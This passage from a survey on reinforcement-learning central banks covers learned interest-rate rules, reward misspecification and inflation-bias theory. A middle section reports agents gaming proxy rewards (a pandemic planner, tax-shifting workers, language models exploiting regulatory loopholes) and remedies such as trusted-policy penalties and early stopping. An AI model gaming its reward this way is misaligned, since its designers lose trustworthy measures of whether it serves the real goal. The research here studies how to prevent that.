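| Linear, Taylor rule | 2.64 | 1.28 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Linear, learned rule | 2.98 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| Strongly nonlinear, Taylor rule | 5.48 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| Strongly nonlinear, learned rule | 2.28 | 1.48 | 2.55 | 0.51 |

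The learned rule's result is more impressive because the rule has less information than the Taylor rule, which uses the exact natural rate. When Flak added realistic errors to the Taylor rule's estimate of that rate, the Taylor rule's loss rose by 17%.

In the fitted economy, the learned rule controlled inflation slightly worse than the Taylor rule. Most of its advantage came from smoother interest rates, which the Taylor rule was not designed to produce. Excluding the losses assigned to rate changes shrinks the advantage from 11% to about 0.5%. With those losses included, the advantage is 6% against a Taylor rule whose coefficients were tuned to the simulator. The gain also disappears in the linear economy, although the linear and kinked versions fit the data almost equally well.

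To compare the agent with history, Flak used a version that observes the previous two policy rates and gave it the inflation and output estimates available at the time. From 1965 to 2020, its recommendations had a correlation of 0.87 with the Fed's decisions, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule. Its typical error was 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 for the Taylor rule.

This is evidence that the rule behaves recognisably like a central bank, but an error of 2.5 points is very large for an interest rate. Resembling the Fed also isn't the agent's objective, and the Fed may have been wrong. If the two previous rates were the Fed's own, some of the correlation would be automatic, because policy rates usually change little from one quarter to the next. The result also depends on the choice of data. The correlation fell below the Taylor rule's when the output gap estimates had a markedly different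 average and spread from those in the simulator, which Flak takes as a sign of overfitting.

### Insurance or arithmetic?

Flak illustrates the rule's caution with one 75-quarter example, chosen for its inflation outbreaks. Under the learned rule, the output gap averaged −1.1% and inflation averaged 2.6%, compared with −0.7% and 3.0% under the Taylor rule. Output averaged below its natural level under both rules, which suggests that the learned rule's caution explains only part of its negative output gap.

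The rest follows from the inflation equation. Its coefficients on expected and past inflation add up to 1.06, and it has no constant to offset the excess. If expected and past inflation are both 2%, they produce inflation of 2.12%, and the bank needs an output gap of about −0.5% to bring it back to 2%. With a gap of zero, inflation would settle at about 3.3%. The simulator's "natural" output is therefore too high for the inflation target. Even without shocks, a bank with Flak's weights would do best with a gap of about −0.3% and inflation of about 2.5%.

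The kink adds a real reason for caution within the simulator. With the gap at −0.5%, inflation of 3% falls only to 2.9% the next quarter, while inflation of 1% rises to about 1.5%. An overshoot therefore lasts much longer than an undershoot, so a bank that doesn't know which shock will come next has reason to lean towards low inflation.

This insurance adds substantially to the loss in the example. Counting only the averages, the quarterly loss is 0.6² + 4 × 1.1² = 5.2 under the learned rule and 1² + 4 × 0.7² = 3.0 under the Taylor rule. Under the learned rule's own reward, its lower output is worthwhile only if it brings smaller swings in inflation, output or interest rates.

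An earlier version of the simulator led to the opposite behaviour. In that version, expectations could fall along with inflation, and a bank stuck at a zero interest rate could face a deflationary spiral. The agent kept inflation above target to avoid one. Flak considered this unrealistic and changed how expectations respond to low inflation. Each form of caution was a sensible response to the economy in which the agent trained, so neither is good evidence about what a real central bank should do.

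The same applies to the rule's behaviour near the lower bound. When output falls unusually far, the agent quickly cuts the rate to zero and keeps it there until output recovers. There is a sound argument for cutting early, because a bank that waits may later need a cut it can't make. But with the rate at zero and an output gap of −2%, the agent doesn't raise the rate until inflation reaches about 6%, when Taylor's original formula would set it at 9%. The reward can explain this delay without an insurance motive, because a gap of −2% and inflation of 6% each lower it by 16 points.

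Flak could separate these explanations by adding a constant of −0.12 to the inflation equation and retraining the agent with and without the kink. If output returned to its natural level with the constant alone, the caution would come mostly from the arithmetic of the original equation. If output stayed low only with the kink, the insurance explanation would be stronger, but it would still depend on whether the kink is credible.

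### Different rules with similar rewards

Flak warns that a complex economy may have several strategies with satisfactory rewards, so a trained rule can score nearly as well as the best one while recommending quite different interest rates. In the linear economy in the table, for example, the two rules have the same total loss, but the Taylor rule keeps inflation closer to target and the learned rule keeps output and interest rates steadier. That difference might matter a great deal to people who live with the results, even though both rules earn the same reward.

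Random variation makes it even harder to tell rules apart. In Wang and colleagues' economy, the Taylor rule scored 32 points better than never changing the rate, but totals varied so much that the standard error of this difference is about 46, even with 200 test runs of each rule. Their test therefore can't reliably distinguish the Taylor rule from a fixed rate.

When several rules have similar scores, a designer needs another way to choose between them, such as robustness. Flak mostly leaves this to future work, but suggests drawing new parameters for the simulator at the start of each run, so that a rule has to work in many possible economies, or training a second agent to make the bank fail. Flak also proposes testing the finished rule in other economists' models, as the Bundesbank study did with its linear rules.

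Kitagawa and Martinalli found that the best path for interest rates from 2006 was smoother and more moderate when they accounted for uncertainty about their model's parameters than when they treated their estimates as exact. This suggests that training on varied economies might make an agent more cautious, since an agent trained in a single economy doesn't have to allow for such uncertainty.

Flak trained a new agent in FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy. The agent's loss was 5% below the Taylor rule's, with steadier inflation but larger swings in unemployment and interest rates. This is a preliminary test of the training method, and it does not show how the original rule, with its low output and early cuts to zero, would perform in FRB/US.

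## Gaming measured in other simulated policy problems: pandemics, taxes and firms

A brief search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that measures gaming by a learned central bank, though one may exist. Measuring gaming requires two scores for the same learned rule, one from the reward used to train it and one from a fuller statement of the goal. The closest evidence comes from a simulated pandemic, for which researchers have published both scores.

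Among simulators that include a central bank, *EconGym* comes nearest to measuring gaming. One of its experiments compares 33 combinations of learned and rule-based authorities for taxes, pensions and interest rates. When the algorithm PPO trained all three authorities, the economy lasted 5 years, compared with 73 years when the only authority was a central bank following the Taylor rule. This looks like failed training rather than gaming, because EconGym's central bank never receives a negative reward, so an early end can only reduce its total reward.

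Another combination used an economist's tax formula with learned pension and monetary authorities. The economy lasted 79 years, and GDP was 13% higher than with the Taylor rule alone. But people worked 27% more, consumed half as much and had 6% lower welfare. That resembles the long hours and unsold goods that the J.P. Morgan reward would favor. The central bank is an unlikely cause, since its reward falls when growth exceeds the target. The pension authority sets the retirement age and is rewarded for keeping the pension fund solvent, so later retirement is a better explanation for the extra work. The comparison can't confirm this, because it changes all three authorities at once.

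### A pandemic planner with one missing cost

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulators, one of which models COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each simulated day, the agent receives test results but not the true number of infections. It then tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions, which have five stages. The true reward counts health, economic and political costs, but the proxy leaves out the political cost, such as public anger at restrictions that seem to have no cause.

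Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy reward and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. Larger networks earned more proxy reward, but beyond a certain size the true reward fell sharply. The larger networks had learned to impose restrictions much sooner, while hospitals still had few patients. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the public would have found the measures hard to understand.

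Many public-health officials would prefer the larger network's rule. The rule counts as gaming only if the goal should include political cost, and a designer who forgot that cost would see nothing wrong in the scores.

More information had a similar but weaker effect. When the simulator tested more people at random, the agents earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. A second pandemic proxy included every factor in the true reward but gave health too little weight, and it did not lower the true reward.

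As networks grew across the four simulators, the true reward fell under only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but under four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing too narrowly. Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a central bank's designer should worry less about a slightly wrong λ than about replacing the output gap with the level of production.

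Checking the proxy against ordinary behaviour would have given little warning of gaming, because the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for fully trained agents.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad rules without using the true reward, by comparing each network's decisions with those of a trusted network. For the pandemic they had 13 networks, 6 of them problematic, giving 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable network. The best detector, based on the range of differences during a run, gave the problematic network the higher score in 37 pairs. A detector based on the average difference did so in only 19, slightly fewer than the 21 expected by chance. An average could easily miss an agent that behaves normally most of the time and strangely at a few important moments.

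### Paying a price for straying from a trusted rule

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures the damage from reward hacking in the same pandemic simulator. It defines reward hacking relative to a trusted rule, called the base policy. A reward is a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a rule trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

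This definition excludes two cases that people might otherwise call hacking. In the first, the reward is bad because it has no relation to the goal. In the second, the trained rule is mediocre but still better than the trusted one. What counts as hacking also depends on the choice of trusted rule, since almost any trained rule would be acceptable compared with a very poor one.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty for behaving differently from the trusted rule:

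objective = average proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted rule, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how much the two rules differ in how often each kind of situation occurs. To calculate it, we divide each situation's frequency under the learned rule by its frequency under the trusted rule, average these ratios weighted by the learned rule's frequencies, and subtract 1.

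Suppose an economy is in a boom in 10% of quarters under the trusted rule and in 20% under the learned one. Then χ² is 0.2 × (0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × (0.8/0.9) − 1 = 0.11. If the learned rule raises the share of boom quarters to 60%, χ² is 2.78. The penalty should be larger when the proxy correlates more weakly with the true reward, because the proxy is a poorer guide to what the designer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a rule that scores higher than the trusted rule on the penalized proxy reward must also earn more true reward.

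The table shows the true reward in the pandemic simulator. Each trained result is the median of five training runs. KL divergence, another measure of difference, grows more slowly when the learned rule does something very unusual.

| Rule | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trusted rule | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −29.57 |
| Penalty on different decisions (KL) | −12.20 |
| Penalty on different situations (χ²) | −10.68 |
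| Penalty on different situations (KL) | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made the result far worse than not training at all. The best penalty prevented this and achieved about a fifth of the improvement possible with the true reward. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each row, but a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength without knowing which is best.

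Penalising the agent for decisions that differed from the trusted rule's did little more than hold it at that rule's level. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated diabetes patient to show that small differences in decisions can add up to a very different situation. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted rule's decisions while the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. A central bank that keeps its rate half a percentage point too low for years poses the same problem. No single decision looks strange, but inflation may end up in a range that the trusted rule would never have allowed.

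Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that a penalty for straying from the original model barely reduced the loopholes that language models discovered in simulated regulations.

### Why the true reward rises first and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why training on a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. They represent each rule as a point whose coordinates are how often the rule takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible rules form a solid with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training on a reward moves the rule as far as possible in that direction.

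Suppose the policy rule is a point on a flat map, where moving east means steadier inflation and moving north means longer working hours. The proxy adds 1 for each step east and 0.5 for each step north, while the true reward adds 1 for each step east and subtracts 0.2 for each step north. The directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are 38 degrees apart. Training first moves the rule north-east, and both rewards rise because inflation becomes steadier. Eventually the rule reaches a wall in the east, because shocks keep inflation from getting any steadier. Training then moves the rule north along the wall, which raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

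Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with different pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This shows that training on a flawed proxy is often harmless, but these worlds are much simpler than an economy, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often a central bank would game its reward.

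Their remedy is to stop training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

where θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. On the map, the proxy gains 1.12 per step on the way to the wall and 0.5 per step along it. With θ at 38 degrees the threshold is 0.69, so training stops at the wall. With θ at 20 degrees the threshold is 0.38, and training continues while the true reward falls.

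In the experiments, the method always prevented the fall when it had the correct angle. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On the map, a designer who slightly valued long hours would lose by stopping at the wall.

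The two remedies rely on nearly the same number, since √(1 − r²) equals sin(θ) if r is the cosine of θ. But unlike Karwowski and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues give more weight to situations that the trusted rule often encounters, so a designer can't copy the number from one method to the other. Both methods require the designer to judge how wrong the reward could be, and neither can detect when that judgement is too optimistic.

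Early stopping would change how researchers choose a learned central bank. Flak, for example, kept the version with the highest reward, but Karwowski and colleagues' method would favour an earlier one if late gains in reward were small and came from large changes in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues also found that the problem was milder when agents gave less weight to later rewards. That is little help to a central bank, which must give weight to later rewards because its decisions take effect slowly.

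### Workers who avoid tax and firms that gain market power

Only one agent learned in the pandemic simulation and in the artificial worlds. Economic simulators often have several learning agents, and the others can learn to exploit the policymaker's rule.

The AI Economist (Zheng et al., 2022) simulates workers who gather materials, trade and build, and a planner who sets income tax. The workers and the planner both learn through reinforcement learning. According to Rawat, the learned taxes beat a standard formula from economics by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on another, equality multiplied by productivity. The highest marginal rates fell on middle incomes, and highly skilled workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income over time.

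A tax schedule of that shape can make this profitable. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 50 units of income in a period, 50% on the next 50 and 20% on everything above 100. A worker who earns 100 in each of two periods pays 60 in total. One who earns nothing in the first period and 200 in the second pays 50. Both do the same amount of work, but the planner collects less tax from the second worker and measures more inequality within each period.

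Rawat is inconsistent about where this happened. Elsewhere in the survey, Rawat describes the AI Economist's world as too small to bring out such behaviour and attributes the behaviour to TaxAI, a later simulator with up to 10,000 households. By either account, learning taxpayers found ways around the tax rules in at least one simulator.

The workers exploited the planner's rule rather than gaming their own reward, which was to earn and consume as much as they could for the effort. Households and firms might do the same to a central bank, for example by delaying purchases when its rule makes a rate cut predictable. A bank trained with households that cannot adapt would be unprepared for this. Zheng and colleagues first trained their workers under random taxes, so that they could respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to learn. A designer could train households under random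 interest rates for the same reason.

Brusatin and colleagues (2024) instead let firms learn. They started from an existing simulator with 1,000 households, 100 consumer-goods firms, 20 capital-goods firms and one bank. The consumer-goods firms originally set prices and production by following market trends. Brusatin and colleagues replaced some of them with firms that learned from profits, using a simple table of situations and actions.

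Rawat reports that the learning firms found three different strategies, depending on how strong competition was and how many firms were learning. When the firms learned separately, they split into groups with different strategies, and their market power and profits rose. A larger share of learning firms always increased total output but sometimes made it more volatile.

The firms pursued profit, as their designers intended, so this isn't gaming either. But it could mislead a central bank. If the bank's reward includes a bonus for squared production, the higher output and the volatility both raise its reward, even though the bank caused neither. If the firms use their market power to raise prices, the bank may respond with higher interest rates, which would reduce spending without making the market more competitive.

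### What an interest rate changes

A short list of options does not protect against gaming. The pandemic planner had three possible moves and five levels of restriction, about as few as the central banks in the published simulators. Its tool is stronger than theirs, however. New restrictions directly change how the simulated population behaves, whereas an interest rate affects prices only after households or firms have changed their decisions. A central bank therefore has fewer ways to produce a bizarre economy, and it may need many quarters to do so.

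This weakness makes gaming less likely but also harder to detect. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network's early restrictions were obvious from its decisions. A slightly low interest rate is not obvious, and neither is its effect on output when random shocks move output much more. An alarm for a central bank should therefore compare whole runs, including hours worked and unsold stock, not just interest rates.

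The effect of network size may not carry over well to central banks. The published central-bank agents observe only a few numbers, and in Wang and colleagues' economy a simple table did as well as a neural network, so a larger network may find little that a smaller one would miss. Simple learners aren't necessarily safe, though. Brusatin and colleagues' firms also used tables, and they learned strategies that raised their market power.

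### The Taylor rule as a trusted rule

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty is the easier remedy to apply to a central bank, because economists already have a rule that many of them trust. *SimCity* has a version suitable for a simulator:

policy rate = max(natural rate + target + α × (inflation − target) + β × (output − natural output), 0)

With a natural rate of 2%, a target of 2%, α = 1.5, β = 0.5 and the output gap in per cent, this is Taylor's original formula with a floor at zero. SimCity estimates natural output by fitting a straight line to output. For a trusted rule, the designer should calculate this trend once and keep it fixed. Otherwise, a bank could hide the fact that it was slowly pushing output up, because the trend could rise too.

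The designer would first run the simulator many times with the trusted rule and record the results. The trusted rule needs some added randomness, because χ² becomes infinite if the learned rule does anything the trusted rule never does. If the reward depends only on prices and production, the designer can compare situations and ignore interest rates.

To estimate r, suppose the bank trains on the normalised J.P. Morgan reward with λ = 0.25, while the true goal is the quadratic loss with the same λ. Suppose also that under the Taylor rule, inflation typically misses its target by two points and output its natural level by 2%, with both misses normally distributed and unrelated. The correlation r is then only about 0.05. The two rewards are consistent on inflation, but inflation hardly affects the J.P. Morgan score, and they conflict on booms.

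The penalty would then be almost at full strength. No change in behaviour can raise the average reward by more than σ × √χ², so the penalty removes at least a fraction √(1 − r²) of any gain. The table gives this fraction for three cases.

| Training reward | Typical misses | r | Minimum share of any gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan reward | 2 points, 2% | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| J.P. Morgan reward | 20 points, 20% | 0.44 | 90% |
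| Quadratic loss with λ = 0.5 instead of 0.25 | 2 points, 2% | 0.98 | 22% |

In the first case, the bank would have almost no reason to depart from the Taylor rule. The penalty would prevent gaming but also make training pointless, so the designer would do better to repair the reward. The second case is closer to the large price swings in ABIDES-Economist, where inflation has more influence on the score. In the third case, the reward has the right form but the wrong weight, so the bank can still learn a good deal.

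Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the penalty during training with a second neural network, which learns to distinguish the learned rule's results from the trusted rule's. The easier it is to identify a quarter's results as the learned rule's, the more reward the agent loses. For a central bank, this could discourage a steady build-up of unsold goods even if the designer had not anticipated it, provided the second network observes firms' inventories.

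Outside a worked example, the designer can't calculate r exactly, because that would require writing down the true goal, and a designer who could do that would train on it instead. Economists could score a sample of simulated histories by hand, and the designer could estimate r by correlating their scores with the reward. If the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to use the lower end of its range, which gives a larger penalty.

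The trusted rule also has to work in the simulator. The Taylor rule did badly in the Bundesbank study's neural-network economy, so a penalty for straying from it would have kept the agent close to a bad policy. The "balanced approach" rule would have been a safer choice there. A designer should therefore compare several hand-written rules in the simulator before trusting any of them.

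## Central banks that aim for more output than the economy can sustain

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists modeled central banks that have a reason to push output above its natural level. In these models, the bank can do so only by creating more inflation than people expect. People come to expect the extra inflation, output returns to its natural level, and the inflation remains. Economists call this inflation bias. A short calculation gives its size for any reward, including the squared production term in ABIDES-Economist. Economists proposed to remedy the bias by changing the bank's reward.

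### Planning against people who plan ahead

Kydland and Prescott (1977) show in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government with the right goal and knowledge of how the economy works can still do worse by choosing the best action in each period than by committing to a rule. The usual mathematics of planning assumes that the future depends only on past and present decisions. That is fair for a rocket, but people also act on what they expect the government to do later.

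One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government could commit to never building dams there, people would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best choice. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for the dams, even though it makes the best decision available at each point.

Inflation works the same way if firms and workers set wages and prices in advance. When inflation is higher than they expected, employment rises for a while. A bank that values the extra jobs will create some surprise inflation, and people who understand the bank's goals will allow for it. Inflation then settles at the rate where the harm from raising it further would outweigh the extra jobs. Kydland and Prescott show that unemployment is no lower at that rate than it would be with stable prices. This happens in their model even though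 the policymaker takes the whole future into account, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people expect today.

### The bias under three rewards

Measure output as a multiple of natural output and inflation as a fraction, so that 2% is 0.02. Output is

y = ȳ + b × (π − expected π)

where ȳ is natural output, π is inflation and b is the effect of surprise inflation on output. With b = 0.5, one unexpected point of inflation raises output by 0.5%. If people forecast correctly, the bracket is zero and output equals ȳ at any inflation rate.

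The bank sets inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats those expectations as fixed. It raises inflation until a further small rise would cost as much as it earns. With a target of π\* and a penalty of (π − π\*)², the cost is 2(π − π\*) for each unit of inflation. The same unit raises output by b, and the value of that depends on the output term in the reward:

- **A gap target**, −λ(y − ȳ − k)². The bank aims for output k above its natural level. At natural output, another unit of output is worth 2λk, so 2(π − π\*) = 2λbk and inflation exceeds the target by λbk.
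- **A linear bonus**, +λy. Another unit is always worth λ, and inflation exceeds the target by λb/2.
- **A squared bonus**, +λy². Another unit is worth 2λy, which is 2λȳ at natural output, and inflation exceeds the target by λbȳ.

The table uses λ = 0.25, b = 0.5, ȳ = 1, k = 0.05 and a target of 2%. The values of b and k are illustrations, not estimates.

| Output term | Formula | Points above target | Inflation | Extra output |
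|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap target 5% above natural output | λbk | 0.6 | 2.6% | 0 |
| Linear bonus | λb/2 | 6.25 | 8.25% | 0 |
| Squared bonus | λbȳ | 12.5 | 14.5% | 0 |

In all three cases, the inflation bias equals b/2 multiplied by the value of another unit of output at the natural level. The ordinary quadratic loss has no bias because its output penalty is lowest at the natural level, which makes that value zero. The squared bonus causes as much inflation as a gap target with k = 1, so the bank behaves on average as if it aimed to double the economy's sustainable output.

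The squared bonus can also leave the reward with no finite optimum. For given expectations, the inflation penalty and the bonus both grow with the square of inflation, so the net coefficient on squared inflation is −1 + λb². If λb² is below 1, the penalty eventually outgrows the bonus and there is a best inflation rate. Otherwise the reward keeps rising with inflation. In the example λb² is only 0.06. It reaches 1 at b = 2 when λ = 0.25, and at b = 1 with the λ of 1 that Dong and colleagues used.

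If people expect 2% inflation in the first year, the bank with the squared bonus does best by choosing 15.3%, which raises output 6.7% above its natural level. If people expect 15.3% the following year, the bank chooses 14.4% and output falls slightly below its natural level. Within a few years inflation settles at 14.5%. By then the bank's reward is 0.016 a period lower than it would be with inflation and expectations both at 2%. The bank can't reach that outcome on its own, because if people did expect 2%, it would do best to surprise them with higher inflation again.

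Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, used a loss with a gap target and let the natural rate of unemployment vary. Their bank aims for an unemployment rate that is a fixed fraction of the natural rate, so it is further from its goal when the natural rate is high. It creates more inflation in those periods and appears to be fighting unemployment, but people expect the extra inflation, so the policy has no effect on unemployment.

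A squared bonus reverses the timing, so the bank would create the most inflation when the economy least needed help. The bias is λbȳ, which grows with natural output. If good luck raised natural output by half, the bias would rise from 12.5 to 18.75 points. If bad luck lowered natural output by a third, the bias would fall from 12.5 to 8.3 points.

### What a patient bank could promise

The bank might do better if it cared about its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, analysed this with a linear benefit from surprise inflation. In their example, people trust the bank until it creates more inflation than it promised. People then expect the full inflation bias for one period before trusting the bank again.

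With the linear bonus above, a bank that promised 2% and delivered 8.25% would gain 0.0039 in the period of the surprise. It would lose the same amount in the next period, when people expected high inflation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts for slightly less than the gain, so the bank can't credibly promise to hit its target exactly. It needs only a little leeway, though. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is above target by

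bias × (1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

where γ is the discount factor. This is 0.03 points at γ = 0.99 and 0.33 points at γ = 0.9. Patience removes nearly all of the bias, even with a punishment that lasts a single period.

A learned bank with γ = 0.99 wouldn't necessarily get this benefit. Households would have to remember whether the bank had kept its promise and adjust their expectations, and training might not teach them to do so. A known final period also undermines the promise. The bank has no reputation to protect in the last quarter, so households expect the full inflation bias then, whatever it did before. A surprise in the quarter before therefore goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

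### Three ways to change the reward

Suppose society's goal is the ordinary quadratic loss with λ = 0.25, but the bank's reward has the squared bonus. The classic remedies try to achieve the right inflation rate by giving the bank a reward that differs from society's goal.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker who cares more about inflation relative to employment than society does. In the reward, this means a lower λ. The designer would have to cut λ from 0.25 to 0.02 to lower the bias caused by the squared bonus to one point, and to 0 to remove it completely.

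Rogoff's banker does too little to protect employment when a large shock hits supply, so the best weight on inflation is large but finite. This result assumes that the banker would otherwise respond to shocks in the right direction, which a bank with a squared bonus doesn't do.

Suppose a temporary shock lowers output by 4% after people have formed their expectations, and natural output is unchanged. Under the quadratic loss, the bank allows some extra inflation to soften the fall. Under the squared bonus, another unit of output is worth less when output is low, so the bank reduces inflation and deepens the slump. Lowering λ in the squared bonus reduces both the bias and this harmful response, so the best weight on output in this form of reward is zero.

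*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) treats the problem as designing an employment contract. In the standard one-period model, the best contract ties the banker's reward to realised inflation. For a learned bank, the designer would subtract c × (π − π\*) from the reward. This lowers inflation by c/2, so offsetting the excess inflation from the squared bonus requires c = 2λbȳ = 0.25. Each point of inflation then lowers the bank's reward by an extra 0.0025, whether inflation is above or below target. The linear bonus requires half that value of c, and the gap target requires a twentieth.

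In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson (1995) proposed an even simpler change, which is to set the bank's inflation target at the rate society wants minus the bias. To deliver 2% inflation, the official target would have to be 1.4% with the gap target, −4.25% with the linear bonus, and −10.5% with the squared bonus (an annual price ratio of 0.895).

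Walsh's penalty and Svensson's target are the same reward in this model. If the target is lower by d, the inflation term becomes

−(π − π\* + d)² = −(π − π\*)² − 2d(π − π\*) − d²

The last part is a constant, and the middle part is Walsh's penalty with c = 2d.

The next table shows how each remedy would cope with the 4% shock.

| Bank's reward | Average inflation | Inflation after the shock | Output relative to natural |
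|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss, λ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 2.5% | −3.8% |
| Squared bonus, λ = 0.25 | 14.5% | 14.0% | −4.3% |
| Squared bonus, λ = 0.02 (Rogoff) | 3.0% | 3.0% | −4.0% |
| Squared bonus with Walsh's penalty or Svensson's target | 2.0% | 1.5% | −4.3% |

Walsh showed that his contract gives both the right average inflation and the best response to shocks. Svensson concluded that a lower inflation target works better than a conservative banker. Both results depend on an output term that penalizes distance from a goal. Their remedies correct average inflation when applied to the squared bonus, but the bank still makes slumps worse. Replacing the bonus with an output-gap penalty would fix both problems without any adjustment for bias.

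The remedies also assume that the bias is known and stable. If the designer set c = 0.25 and good luck then raised natural output by half, inflation would still be 6.25 points above target. If natural output were instead a third below normal, inflation would be 4.2 points below target. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood studied a bias that changes with news about the economy and found that a conservative banker can be worth having even alongside a contract or a lower target, if the contract or target can't adjust to every situation. The same holds here, since reducing λ to 0.05 and adjusting Walsh's penalty to match would shrink the errors to 1.25 points above target and 0.8 below.

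Svensson also found that when changes in output or unemployment persist, a target that moves with the state of the economy can remove the bias but leaves inflation too variable. Combining such a target with a conservative banker solves both problems. Svensson concedes that inflation may exceed these targets on average and that people may not find them credible, but considers them much easier to introduce than contracts. A program can follow a target whether or not it is credible, but anyone who inspected a learned bank and saw a target of −10.5% would need to know why it was there.

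The two remedies stop being equivalent when the designer doesn't know how much the banker cares about inflation. Suppose a banker gives inflation misses half the assumed weight, which doubles the bias to 25 points. Svensson's lower target still removes only 12.5 points, because the banker also gives half the weight to the part of the target meant to offset the bias. Walsh's penalty is a separate payment whose effect doubles along with the bias, so inflation is 2%. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a paper published by the Bank of England, similarly finds, in a fuller model, that Walsh's contract serves society better than a lower target when the banker's preferences are uncertain. This matters less for a program, since its designer sets the weights.

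### Do real central bankers aim too high?

Bennett McCallum, an American economist, objected that a central bank which understands the argument can see that surprise inflation brings no lasting gain, so it can stop trying to create it. McCallum also doubted that contracts solve the problem, since a government tempted by extra output would have little reason to enforce them. Alan Blinder, vice chair of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, reported never having felt the temptation there. Blinder's remedy is to tell the bank to aim for the natural rate, which sets k = 0 in the formula and removes the bias.

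Barro and Gordon assume that the central bank wants unemployment below its natural rate. Income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so the natural rate may be higher than is good for society, and a bank that shares the public's preferences would then want to push unemployment below it. Their second paper adds a financial motive. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of surprise inflation reduced the real value of its debt by about $10 billion, more than the $8 billion it received that year from creating money. These are reasons a government might want surprise inflation, but they are not evidence that central bankers try to create it.

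Another reply is that a bank can aim too high by mistake. If it overestimates natural output by 5% and people know this, it behaves like the bank with k = 0.05. A third reply, from Alex Cukierman, is that a bank may aim for natural output but fear recessions more than booms. Since it can't predict shocks perfectly, it will tend to stimulate too much to guard against recession, and people will expect the resulting inflation.

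The small size of the bias is a problem for the theory as an explanation of the 1970s, when American inflation passed 10%. With λ = 0.25 and b = 0.5, a bank with a gap target would have to aim for output 64% above its natural level to produce inflation 8 points above target. A modestly ambitious output goal does not lead to double-digit inflation by itself, although larger values of λ and b would make the explanation more plausible.

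These arguments don't solve the problem for a learned central bank with a production bonus. Blinder and his colleagues could read the literature and decide not to pursue extra output, but a program trained on the bonus has no other goal to follow instead. McCallum's doubt about enforcement also matters little here, because the training code applies a penalty automatically.

### A central bank that learns the wrong lesson from good data

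Kydland and Prescott also considered a government that doesn't know how the economy works. The government estimates a model, chooses the best policy for that model, and estimates again after people have adjusted. In most of their examples this process settled on a policy that was worse than a good rule. In some plausible examples the process never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. Anyone who repeatedly fits a simulator to new data and retrains a central-bank agent in it would follow the same procedure.

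Thomas Sargent built a theory of American inflation around such a government in a 1999 book. Sargent and Söderström (2000) summarise the book in *The conquest of American inflation*, and Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002) work out the mathematics in *Escaping Nash Inflation*. The government in this theory tries to keep the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment low, and it controls inflation except for small random errors. Inflation actually affects unemployment only when it is unexpected, but the government doesn't know that expectations matter and estimates a simple relation between the two.

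QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, part of an online course in computational economics, gives a numerical example. Natural unemployment is 5%, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The government comes to believe that

unemployment = 10 − inflation

Given this belief, the best choice is 5% inflation, which yields 5% unemployment and a loss of 5² + 5² = 50. The government thinks zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10% and the loss to 100. But zero inflation would actually leave unemployment at 5% once people expected it, and the loss would fall to 25.

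The government can't detect its error from the data. Inflation and unemployment both average 5%, which fits its equation. Unemployment also falls by one point for each extra point of inflation, as the equation predicts, because the small random errors in inflation are surprises. Cho and colleagues call this outcome a self-confirming equilibrium, meaning that the government is wrong only about policies it never tries. Inflation is as high as it would be if the government understood the economy but couldn't commit to a rule.

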